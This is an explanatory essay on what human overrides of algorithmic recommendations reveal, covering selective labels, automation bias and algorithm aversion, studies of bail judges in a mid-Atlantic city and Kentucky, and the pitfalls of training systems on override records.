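# What human overrides of algorithmic recommendations reveal, and whether to learn from them

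## What an override is and why its record is hard to read

Algorithms now recommend actions to people in courts, child-protection agencies, hospitals and software companies. A bail judge sees a risk score and a suggestion to release or detain the defendant, a doctor sees a prompt to start a drug, and a programmer sees a proposed change to a file. A *recommendation* is the action the algorithm proposes to the person who makes the final decision, and an *override* is a decision by that person that differs from the recommendation. A *harsh override* is more severe than the recommendation (detaining the defendant, investigating the family), and a *lenient override* is milder (releasing the defendant, closing the case). These two labels often don't clearly apply in medicine and software, since starting a drug is neither harsher nor milder than withholding it.

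Lawmakers count on overrides as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets a human overseer "disregard, override or reverse" an output (European Commission text, as of July 2026). This requirement is not yet in effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law delayed the obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another.

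Institutions that use such algorithms usually store data on each decision. An *override record* contains the case, the recommendation, what the person did, who they were, any reason they gave and any later outcome. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a medical version with seven entries: the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action that followed, the clinician's identity, the clinic's payment contract, and the patient's later outcome, such as blood pressure after 30 days. It does not include the clinician's reason. Records in many other settings also lack the outcome for at least some cases. These two gaps cause most of the difficulty in reading the records.

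### Why people override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a bail judge's choice in a form that fits many other settings. The algorithm uses the recorded facts about a defendant, X, such as age and earlier arrests, to compute a risk score a(X). It recommends release if a(X) ≤ s. The algorithm's designer sets s, which is a *threshold*, the level of risk above which a person or an algorithm chooses the more severe action. The judge sees X, the score and the recommendation. She also has *private information*, V, which consists of facts that she can see and the algorithm cannot. She uses all of this to form her own estimate of the risk, h, and releases the defendant if h ≤ τ, where τ is her own threshold. A harsh override happens when a(X) ≤ s but h > τ, and a lenient one when a(X) > s but h ≤ τ.

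The judge can therefore override the recommendation without disputing the algorithm's prediction. Suppose she and the algorithm both put a defendant's risk at 30%, but the algorithm's threshold for detention is 40% and hers is 25%. The algorithm recommends release and she detains, but her override doesn't show whether 30% was right. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, treats the choice of threshold as a value judgement. A stricter judge accepts jailing more people who would have done no harm in order to release fewer who will do harm.

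When the estimates themselves differ, defenders of human discretion prefer to explain the difference by private information. For example, a patient may tell her doctor that she has stopped taking her tablets, which the chart does not show, or a judge may notice a gang tattoo. But facts that only the person can see may predict nothing. Angelova and colleagues give the example of whether the local football team won that week. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what the judge takes in beyond the recorded facts into real case-specific information, such as expressions of remorse, and noise, such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. This distinction is hard to draw, because the judge reads both remorse and demeanour from the defendant's face, and a cue counts as information only if it predicts something, which the judge may be wrong about.

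A judge can also misjudge facts that the algorithm uses, for example by giving a defendant's probation status more weight than it deserves. But she may be right to give it more weight than the algorithm does, because many bail algorithms are deliberately simple formulas that only approximate the risk. Prejudice is harder to classify because a judge may either overestimate the risk of defendants from one group or estimate everyone's risk correctly but apply a lower risk threshold to that group. Both lead to additional harsh overrides for the same people.

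Sometimes the person is pursuing a different aim. Algorithms predict outcomes recorded in the available data, while people, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out, tend to reason about something broader, such as whether a patient has a disease or how well an applicant would do the job. In sentencing, judges weigh retribution and deterrence as well as the chance of a new offence. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender because the crime was serious has not mispredicted the risk, and a researcher who reads her decision as a forecast will misunderstand it. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. The problem is smaller where the law limits the aims judges may pursue. In the city that Angelova and colleagues study, for example, bail judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

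The remaining reasons have little to do with the case. A doctor may agree with a recommendation but have no time to explain the drug during the visit. A clinic's protocol may require a specialist's signature first. A nurse who has never started a patient on the drug may refer the patient to a cardiologist because that is safer for the nurse. Fear of blame has the same effect on anyone who expects to be held responsible for one kind of mistake but not the other. These pressures can also lead people to accept recommendations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the reasons, apart from trust, that people rely on a system.

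A database row that reads "recommended: release; decision: detain" fits nearly all of these explanations. Singh and colleagues, who want to learn from such rows, accept that the type of override "is not directly observed" and that they must infer it from patterns across many decisions. A box for written reasons helps somewhat, but the person filling it in may later have to defend the decision. People moved by prejudice are unlikely to write that down, and people who react to noise generally believe they are reacting to information.

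### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even if we ignore motives, we can't simply check whether the overrides turned out well. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 people. A judge releases 80 and detains the other 20. Of the 80, 12 go on to offend, which is 15%. Whether the 20 overrides helped depends on the *counterfactual outcome* for each person she detained, meaning what would have happened if she had decided the other way.

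If 2 of the 20 would have offended, following the algorithm would have led to 14 offences among 100 released people, or 14%. Her overrides raised the rate to 15% because the people she detained were safer, on average, than the ones she released. Choosing 20 people to detain at random would have done better on average. If 10 of the 20 would have offended, following the algorithm would have led to 22 offences, or 22%, and her overrides lowered the rate to 15%. In both cases the record contains 100 recommendations, 20 overrides and 12 offences.

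(Even in the bad case she prevented two offences, at the price of detaining 18 people who would have committed none. Some people would pay that price, and their disagreement with the algorithm's designer would be about thresholds. To keep that question apart from skill at picking out risky people, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at an equal release rate.)

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Selective labels arise when an outcome is visible only for cases decided one way. Earlier human decisions then determine which cases anyone can learn from, and the people with known outcomes are not a random sample. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) extends the problem beyond bail to decisions that screen people in or out.

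Outcomes are missing when an override is harsher than the algorithm's recommendation, but not when it is more lenient. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with records from a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved an application that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right. When the officer refused one that the algorithm would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment data. The same happens in a bail court. If a judge overrides the algorithm to release someone, the record eventually shows how that went, but overriding it to detain someone removes the evidence that could have shown the decision to be a mistake.

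Assigning detained people the offence rate of released people with the same score works only if the judge saw nothing of value beyond the score. In the example, if all 100 people had the same score, this method would assign a 15% rate to the 20 who were detained, or 3 offenders. But the judge may have detained those 20 because of something the score leaves out, so the method assumes an answer to the question of whether she saw anything useful.

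Reporting the whole range is more honest. The algorithm's rate would have been 12% if none of the 20 would have offended, and 32% if all of them would have. The judge's 15% lies between the two, so we can't tell from the record alone whether the judge or the algorithm did better.

Researchers can narrow the range in courts with many judges. When cases are assigned by rota or shift, which researchers call *quasi-random assignment*, each judge gets a comparable mix. A lenient judge then releases some people similar to those a strict colleague detains, and their behaviour can be used to estimate the outcomes missing from the strict judge's records. Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences between decision-makers to build an evaluation method they call contraction. The approach cannot fill in outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, and it does not work in an institution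 where one person decides everything.

Medicine has a similar gap, because treatment decisions can determine whether anyone observes a patient's recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a paper on predicting neurological recovery, uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to the patients whose outcomes are missing. These guesses are informed, but they are still opinions from the same profession whose decisions the algorithm is meant to improve.

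### Too much trust and too little

Two habits identified by psychologists distort override records even when nobody has a hidden aim or private information. One is *automation bias*, which means following a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compares military cadets with the general public, divides the resulting errors into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which the person acts on bad advice. Errors of omission are especially easy to miss in override records because there may be no record when the system made no recommendation.

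*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a recommendation because an algorithm made it, even when the algorithm is the better guide. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, illustrate it with a driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch, arrives late and shrugs off the mistake. If her satellite navigation had made the same mistake, she might well have stopped trusting it.

Automation bias and aversion are not simple opposites. Kahn and colleagues note that someone who trusts a system far too much cannot also be averse to it, but someone free of automation bias may just be using the system sensibly. Their example of rejection is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement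 instead. It is hard to say whether the crew were averse to the machine or panicked, and a log of their decisions would look the same either way.

Automation bias makes acceptances weaker evidence. If a screener accepts 95 recommendations in 100 without much thought, her agreement shows very little about whether they were sound. Her five overrides may deserve more attention than other people's, because something must have made her depart from her usual practice. Algorithm aversion makes overrides weaker evidence, because a person who distrusts the system on principle rejects good and bad recommendations alike. That person's rare acceptances may deserve more attention.

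An acceptance is also weak evidence because the person may have been going to do the same thing anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that in experiments, nobody can infer that participants relied on advice that matched their first answer. Experimenters at least have that first answer, as when Kahn and colleagues had participants identify a target, then showed them advice and let them revise. Courts and hospitals seldom collect a decision made before the recommendation appears, and D'Amour observes that nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision to see how it would have gone without the software.

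Diagnosing either habit also requires knowing whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. After a harsh override in a bail court, the outcome that would show whether the advice was correct is missing.

### Training a system and judging one

An institution can train a system on override records by treating each override as a *preference pair*, a record that someone chose one action over another in the same situation. Developers use many of these pairs to build a *reward model*, which scores how good an action is and then guides another system's training. Companies train chatbots this way on people's choices between answers, and Singh and colleagues propose something similar with clinicians' overrides.

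People can also use the same records to judge a system or its users. A hospital might take a high override rate as a sign that its alerts are poor, while a court administrator might take it as a sign that the judges are stubborn. Without knowing the reasons for the overrides and their outcomes, it is hard to tell which interpretation is right.

*Naive learning* means training a system to treat every override as proof that the recommendation was wrong and every acceptance as proof that it was right. Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case in which three clinicians receive the same recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training believes in the drug but has never started anyone on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third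 clinician accepts because she accepts nearly every recommendation. A naive learner would count two responses for the drug and one against, although only the experienced doctor's response is good evidence about the drug.

A system can learn the wrong lesson from a correct override. When the patient told her doctor that she had stopped taking her tablets, the doctor was right to depart from the recommendation, and the override should count against the system's advice in that case. But the training data contain only her chart, which doesn't show that she had stopped. A system that learns from this override will change its advice for every patient with a similar chart, including those who take their tablets. The remedy is to record whether patients are taking their tablets, because more training on the old charts can't supply that information.

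In the bail example, a naive learner would recommend detention for people who resemble the 20. If 10 of the 20 would have offended, and the recorded facts capture whatever the judge noticed, the new system has learned a real sign of risk. If 2 would have offended, it has copied her mistake. Once judges begin to follow the new recommendations, they release fewer people of that kind, so the outcomes that could have exposed the mistake become even rarer.

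## Bail judges in one American city: most overrides made decisions worse

Bail judges in one large American city saw an algorithm's recommendation in every case and overrode almost one in five. Angelova and colleagues estimate from the court's records that most of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while a few did better. The detailed figures come from their 2023 working paper, which has the same main results as the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

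### The court and its records

The city, which the researchers do not name, is in the mid-Atlantic region. In the mid-2000s, it was among the first in the country to give judges risk scores. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016, when the city adopted a new version of its algorithm, to March 2020, when the pandemic stopped interviews with defendants.

The algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, and turns the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. It recommends release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

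The judge reads a report that contains the scores, the recommendation and several things the algorithm ignores, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address, race and gender, and whether there is a telephone number. A pretrial officer can add a warning, for example that the defendant threatens a victim, and can suggest departing from the algorithm. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and usually lasts less than five minutes, so they have little chance to see whether a defendant looks remorseful. The researchers obtained the reports, so they could see most of what the judges knew.

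The judges detained 3,784 of the 31,992 people the algorithm would have released (12%) and released 3,142 of the 5,863 it would have detained (54%). Overall, they overrode it in 18% of cases. They still paid attention to it, as shown by the drop of nearly 14 percentage points in the release rate at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detain.

Some of these overrides are ambiguous. Besides releasing or detaining someone, a judge can set money bail, which typically requires the defendant or a bail bondsman to put down 10% of the sum. The researchers count defendants who pay as released and those who don't as detained. In 82% of the lenient overrides, the judge had set money bail at the first hearing. The judge in those cases neither followed the advice to detain nor simply let the person go, and the decision counted as an override only because someone paid.

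### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at her own release rate

The study measures pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. Of the people the judges released against the algorithm's advice, 29% committed misconduct, compared with 14% of those they released on its advice. Any judge who sets a higher risk threshold for detention than the algorithm's designer did would produce the same pattern, because the additional people she releases are those the algorithm scores as riskier. The gap is therefore not strong evidence against lenient overrides.

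To remove the effect of thresholds, the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 75% of defendants, they ask how the algorithm would have done if it had released the 75% with the lowest scores. The measure is

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

where M is the share of released people who commit misconduct. A positive number means that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and a negative number means that she did better.

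Suppose there are 100 defendants, 15 of whom would commit misconduct if released. The algorithm gives low scores to 60 (including 3 of the 15), middling scores to 20 (including 5) and high scores to 20 (including 7). Its designer set the threshold so that it recommends releasing the low and middling groups. Of those 80 people, 8 would commit misconduct, or 10%. Three judges each see a group like this.

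| Judge | People released | Misconduct among them | Algorithm at the designer's threshold | Algorithm at the judge's release rate | ΔM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 3 (5%) | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| B | 60 | 6 (10%) | 10% | 5% | +5 points |
| C | 80 | 4 (5%) | 10% | 10% | −5 points |

Judge A detains everyone with a middling or high score. She seems to halve the misconduct rate, but the algorithm would do the same with a stricter threshold. She agrees with its ranking of defendants and disagrees only about the threshold. Judge B seems to match the algorithm, but she detains 40 people to get the result it would achieve by detaining 20, so she ranks defendants worse than it does. Judge C releases as many people as the algorithm recommends, and half as many of them commit misconduct, so she ranks defendants better than it does.

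Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using bail cases from New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges never saw the algorithm's recommendations, so the study could show that an algorithm might beat judges working alone, but not what happens when judges can see its advice and reject it.

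### Estimating what detained people would have done

The court's data include the misconduct rate among defendants the judge released, but not the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants, because it would have released some people she detained. The researchers therefore need to know what the misconduct rate would have been if everyone with a score below a given cutoff had been released.

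The court runs day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so the assignment of cases is quasi-random after adjustment for the time and type of shift. If one judge released everybody below the cutoff, her results would give the missing rate for the other judges too.

Where no judge does this, the researchers extrapolate. For defendants below the cutoff, they plot the share each of the 62 judges released against the misconduct rate among those she released. They draw a straight line through the points and read off its value at 100% release. For example, if judges who release 80% of the group see 12% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 13%, the line reaches 14% at full release. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) had used the quasi-random assignment of judges in a similar way to estimate the average misconduct risk of white and Black defendants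 in New York.

Angelova and colleagues repeat this for nine cutoffs. If the algorithm released only the safest 69% of defendants, an estimated 11.5% of those released would commit misconduct. The estimate rises to 13.8% at the algorithm's actual threshold, which releases 84.5% of defendants, and to 14.7% if everyone is released. They join these points into a curve, which they can compare with any judge's results.

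Without random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best and worst cases for the detained defendants, which would put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%. They also tried a cautious version of their method, which extends each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best and worst cases just for the few defendants beyond that point. This version puts the share between 87% and 90%.

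### How the judges did

At the same release rates, defendants' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better.

In the raw data, 76% of judges are above the algorithm's curve, meaning they did worse than the algorithm. But some judges heard few cases, so their rates are partly luck. When most judges are somewhat worse than the algorithm, more will look better than it by luck than will look worse by luck. Correcting for this raises the share to 90%.

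A judge who detained defendants at random would release a representative sample of them, and 14.7% of those released would commit misconduct no matter how many she released. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than that. Judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, but the misconduct rate among released people was about the same across that range. If the stricter judges had been detaining the riskiest people, the people they released should have had a lower misconduct rate.

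The judges released 83% of defendants, and on average 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Releasing everyone would have lowered that rate to about 15%, which the researchers rightly find surprising. But it would also have increased the number of defendants who committed misconduct, from about 13 in every 100 to about 15.

The comparison with the algorithm holds up much better than the comparison with chance when the researchers change their method or look at particular outcomes and cases.

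| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Extrapolation with a line that can bend | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New arrests for violence only | 94% | 92% |
| Felony cases only | 78% | 14% |
| Other cases only | 81% | 80% |

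The estimate for chance is fragile because it depends on a single number, the misconduct rate if everyone went free. The judges detain nearly half of the people with the highest scores, so the researchers have to extrapolate furthest for them. When they use the line that can bend, the rate is 13.5% instead of 14.7%, and this small change makes many judges look worse than chance. The table also shows that most judges beat chance at foreseeing who would miss court, and at choosing whom to release among people facing felony charges. It is therefore too harsh to say that these judges generally do no better than a coin flip, but at least 74% of them do worse than the algorithm in every version the researchers tried.

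### Whether the judges had other aims

This analysis assumes that the judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law and the court instruct them to do. But a judge might care more about a violent crime than a missed hearing. The researchers therefore weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A judge might also be more lenient toward defendants with jobs or families, or harsher toward certain groups. To check for this, the researchers split the defendants by race, age, education and charge, and most judges did worse than the algorithm within every group. These splits would not reveal a preference based on something the researchers didn't measure, such as whether a defendant has children.

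Some people would object to the aim itself. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that the data scientist Cathy O'Neil sees the question of whom to jail before trial as philosophical and political. A judge who agreed with O'Neil might still break the law in this city by acting on that view. The researchers can therefore fairly say that such a judge fails at her legal task, but not that she misjudges risk.

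Arrests are an imperfect measure too. Police are more likely to arrest someone who lives where they patrol heavily, so a judge who discounts minor arrests in those places would look unskilled. This is somewhat less of a concern because the judges do no better on violent arrests, which probably depend less on patrols.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges up for re-election follow recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and return to normal soon after, with little change in misconduct. A judge whose threshold moves like this will look less skilled than she is. Suppose she ranks defendants perfectly but is lenient in March and strict in October. In March she releases people who are riskier than some of those she detains in October. Over the whole year, there is more misconduct among the people she releases than there would be among those released under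 a steady threshold with the same overall release rate. Her inconsistency therefore looks like poor judgement of risk. The difference may not matter to defendants, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn from her decisions, because her ranking was right within any one month.

### Finding the skilled judges

The researchers warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show which ones beat the algorithm, though they can estimate the share who do much more reliably. To study what good judges do, they sort the 62 judges into two groups. The low-skill group contains judges who are at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group contains everyone else, including any judge who is 80% likely to be worse. It has 19 judges, about three times as many as the estimated 10% who beat the algorithm.

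As a group, the 19 judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other 43 were 3.5 points above it. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same outcomes they then compared, and some of the 19 must have been lucky. To check whether skill exists, they split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose estimated rate was one point above the algorithm's in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half. The differences between judges therefore persist, but the earlier estimates explained only 8% of the variation in the later ones, mostly because both are noisy. A court that tried to trust only skilled judges' overrides would often pick the wrong judges.

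Judges' careers and override habits were little help in identifying the skilled ones either. High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so an administrator couldn't judge accuracy from override rates. Years of experience, gender, race, party and a law degree didn't reliably predict skill. Only previous police work did, with defendants' misconduct rates, relative to the algorithm, about 2.5 points higher under former officers than under other judges.

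One possible reason experience doesn't help is that judges seldom get systematic feedback on the people they release, and get none on those they detain. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found that the gap between algorithms and people at predicting reoffending was particularly large when the people did not immediately learn whether each answer was right. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which released defendants went on to commit misconduct.

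### What the skilled judges did differently

The two groups of judges used the facts in the algorithm's formula in almost the same way. For example, among defendants with the same risk score, high-skill judges were 13 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole, and low-skill judges 15 points less likely. The groups differed in how they used information outside the formula.

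Low-skill judges were more reluctant than their colleagues to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicts misconduct particularly well, according to the researchers. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained a warning from the pretrial officer, even though such warnings do predict misconduct.

They also set money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points for defendants with the same score. To use money bail well, a judge has to guess what the defendant can afford, and the report contains nothing about the defendant's finances. If she guesses wrong, a safe defendant stays in jail or a risky one pays and leaves. High-skill judges more often released people with other conditions, such as drug treatment, supervision or an order to stay away from the victim.

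These conditions suggest another explanation for the high-skill judges' results. The comparison with the algorithm assumes that a defendant's risk is the same whichever judge releases him. But if drug treatment prevents new arrests, a judge who orders it would seem better at predicting misconduct than she is. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because high-skill judges also had misconduct rates 4.6 points lower among defendants with the same score who were released on money bail. The study can't show how much of their success came from prediction and how much from prevention.

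The clearest example of a bad reason for overriding is another defendant's arrest. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a killing, a rape or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendants. Yet judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts. Low-skill judges accounted for the drop. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, plots their release rate at about 12 points below normal two shifts after the event. High-skill judges did not react, although the difference between the groups falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

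After such a case, non-white defendants' chance of release fell by 10 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for white defendants. The people the judges released were no less likely than before to commit misconduct, though this estimate is imprecise. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift. A database of these decisions would show a brief rise in harsh overrides, but the defendants' files would not explain it, because the case that caused it is in another person's file.

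The researchers also surveyed the judges, and 28 of them rated how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to set money bail. High-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less to race and gender. This fits the rest of the evidence but is weak support, because the sample is small, the judges answered one to five years after the decisions, and few judges would readily tell a researcher that they consider race. In the court's data, the two groups differ only slightly in how they treat white and non-white defendants with otherwise similar files, and the difference could be chance.

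### Models that imitate the judges

For anyone who hopes to train a system on overrides, the most useful part of the study is an experiment with models that imitate judges. The researchers trained one model to predict the release decisions of the high-skill judges and another to predict those of the low-skill judges. Both models used only the original algorithm's inputs. To turn each model's predictions into decisions, the researchers ranked defendants by their predicted likelihood of release and released the same share as each real judge had. They then estimated the misconduct rate with the extrapolation method.

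| | Misconduct rate of the judges, compared with the algorithm | Misconduct rate of the model of those judges, compared with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill judges | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |
| Low-skill judges | 3.5 points higher | 0.7 points higher |

The two models did almost equally well, and both came close to the original algorithm. The high-skill judges did 1.7 points better than the model that imitated them. The low-skill judges did 2.8 points worse than theirs, so replacing them with that model would have reduced misconduct.

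Psychologists already knew about the second result and call the technique judgmental bootstrapping. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted simple formulas to the judgements of 29 clinicians who had used personality-test scores to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The formulas were usually a little more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike a clinician, a formula is consistent from one patient to the next. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found that formulas with random weights did about as well as such imitations, as long as each weight had the right sign. This suggests that the imitations succeeded more because of their consistency than because of any expertise they had picked up. Kleinberg and colleagues later found that a model of New York's bail judges also outperformed the judges.

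Goldberg's clinicians saw only the test scores, so a model that imitated them using those scores had the same information they did. Bail judges see more than the algorithm does. In a hypothetical example, 40 defendants look safe from their recorded facts, and 4 of them would commit misconduct if released. Another 40 look risky, and 12 of them would. Two judges each release 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. One judge picks people within each group by mood, so she releases about 3 from each group who would commit misconduct, and her misconduct rate is 15%. The other notices useful details in the reports and releases only 1 such person from each group, for a rate of 5%.

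Both judges usually release people in the first group and usually detain people in the second, so a model trained only on the recorded facts learns the same thing from either judge. If it has to release 40 people, it releases the whole first group, and 10% of them commit misconduct. It does better than the moody judge because it leaves out her mood, but worse than the observant judge because it also leaves out what she noticed.

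This experiment is also close to a direct test of naive learning. A bail judge has only two options, so a system trained to treat every override and every acceptance as right learns to copy the judges. By the study's estimates for all 62 judges, such a system would have had a misconduct rate about 0.5 points above the existing algorithm's, a difference that could be due to chance. The court would have avoided most of the harm from the judges' overrides but also lost all of their benefit.

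The results changed little when the researchers gave the models nine more facts from the reports, including homelessness, a missing telephone number and the pretrial officer's warnings. The high-skill judges still beat the new model of themselves by 1.7 points. Judges mostly decide from the reports, so whatever the skilled ones noticed was probably there, perhaps in the detailed description of the charge. Or they may have noticed nothing special, and their treatment and supervision orders may have kept people out of trouble.

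The researchers propose adding the facts that skilled judges rely on to the algorithm's inputs. The survey suggests starting with mental health, drug problems and financial resources. The court would need to train the algorithm on what defendants did after release, since training it on the judges' decisions would also teach it the habits of the low-skill judges, who decided 79% of the cases. If the conditions of release turn out to be what mattered, better predictions won't be enough. The algorithm would also have to recommend drug treatment, and it can now recommend only detention, release or release with check-ins.

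## Courts in Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin: race, age and blame in overrides

Legislators in Kentucky and Virginia gave judges risk scores in the hope of jailing fewer people, but the judges overrode so many of the recommendations that jailing hardly fell. Compared with the study of the mid-Atlantic city, the research on these two states and on an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, reveals less about how well judges predict and more about what else influences their decisions, including fear of blame, leniency towards the young, and habits that leave Black defendants worse off than white defendants with the same score.

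### Kentucky's default and how quickly it faded

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version that took effect in March 2011, which had twelve yes-or-no questions. A defendant got 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending, 2 for earlier misdemeanour convictions, and 1 if nobody had verified that he could support himself. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges saw the risk level but not the points.

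In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the risk level and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override this default harshly by setting money bail. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, so judges had nothing to override.

If every judge had followed the default, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen from 63% to 100%. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that it rose to 67%, and that within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. Release without money bail rose more, by 13 percentage points by Stevenson's estimate, but The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. The total release rate probably rose less because many people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

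The median judge overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants without money bail, and others almost none. Location mattered too. According to *Justice on a Budget*, 17% of defendants in Boyd County got release without financial conditions in 2018, compared with 65% in neighbouring Lawrence County. The two counties' defendants may differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain that gap.

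### Recommendations as protection from blame

Judges could see the risk levels both before and after June 2011, and the formula for calculating them stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. If a recommendation affects a judge's decision only by informing her about risk, then adding one to a risk level she already knows should not change her decision.

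Albright compares defendants who scored 13, the top of the moderate range, with those who scored 14, the bottom of the high range. Judges already treated the two groups differently before the law because one had the label "high", so Albright subtracts that earlier difference from the later one to isolate the new law's effect on cases near the cutoff. Part of this effect may come from judges who ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright finds that the recommendation made decisions without money bail 30 to 40% more common near the cutoff.

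The recommendation affected decisions even where the score could have given judges almost no new information. Among people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors, decisions without money bail became about 15 percentage points more common.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made the consequences of mistakes less severe for judges. Suppose a judge rates the harm of detaining someone at D, and the harm to herself and others of misconduct by someone she releases at M. She releases a defendant with estimated risk h if h × M ≤ D, so her threshold is D/M. If M is five times D, she releases people with a risk of up to 20%. If a recommendation to release shifts some of the blame for a bad outcome to the legislature, so that M falls to four times D, her threshold rises to 25%. She now also releases people with risks between 20% and 25%, although her estimate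 of their risk hasn't changed.

The results fit this account but don't prove it. A judge who thought she should respect the legislature's default would behave the same way. Under either explanation, the same judge could see two identical defendants, one in May 2011 and one in July, and set money bail only for the first. A system that treats the July release as evidence that the second defendant was safer would be learning from the effect of the recommendation on the judge.

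Blame may also explain why harsh overrides are so common. Stevenson and Doleac point out that voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but may never notice that she locked up someone harmless. Twenty-nine American states elect their trial judges. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant against a recommendation to detain has nobody to share the blame with. This may be why bail judges follow such advice more often just before elections, a pattern Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024). In New Jersey, where the governor appoints the judges, jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk scores, but the reform also changed many other things.

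Some judges also cite scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which is based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. A judge who mentions a high score when she detains someone may have decided to detain him before she looked at the score.

### Race in Kentucky's overrides

The previous version of the paper (Albright, 2024) also compared the law's effects on Black and white defendants, but this comparison is not among the main results of the 2025 version. The data cover about 142,000 cases, 16% of them with Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid money bail, but afterwards white defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it. The recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 17.5 points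 for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, so judges overrode it more often for Black defendants.

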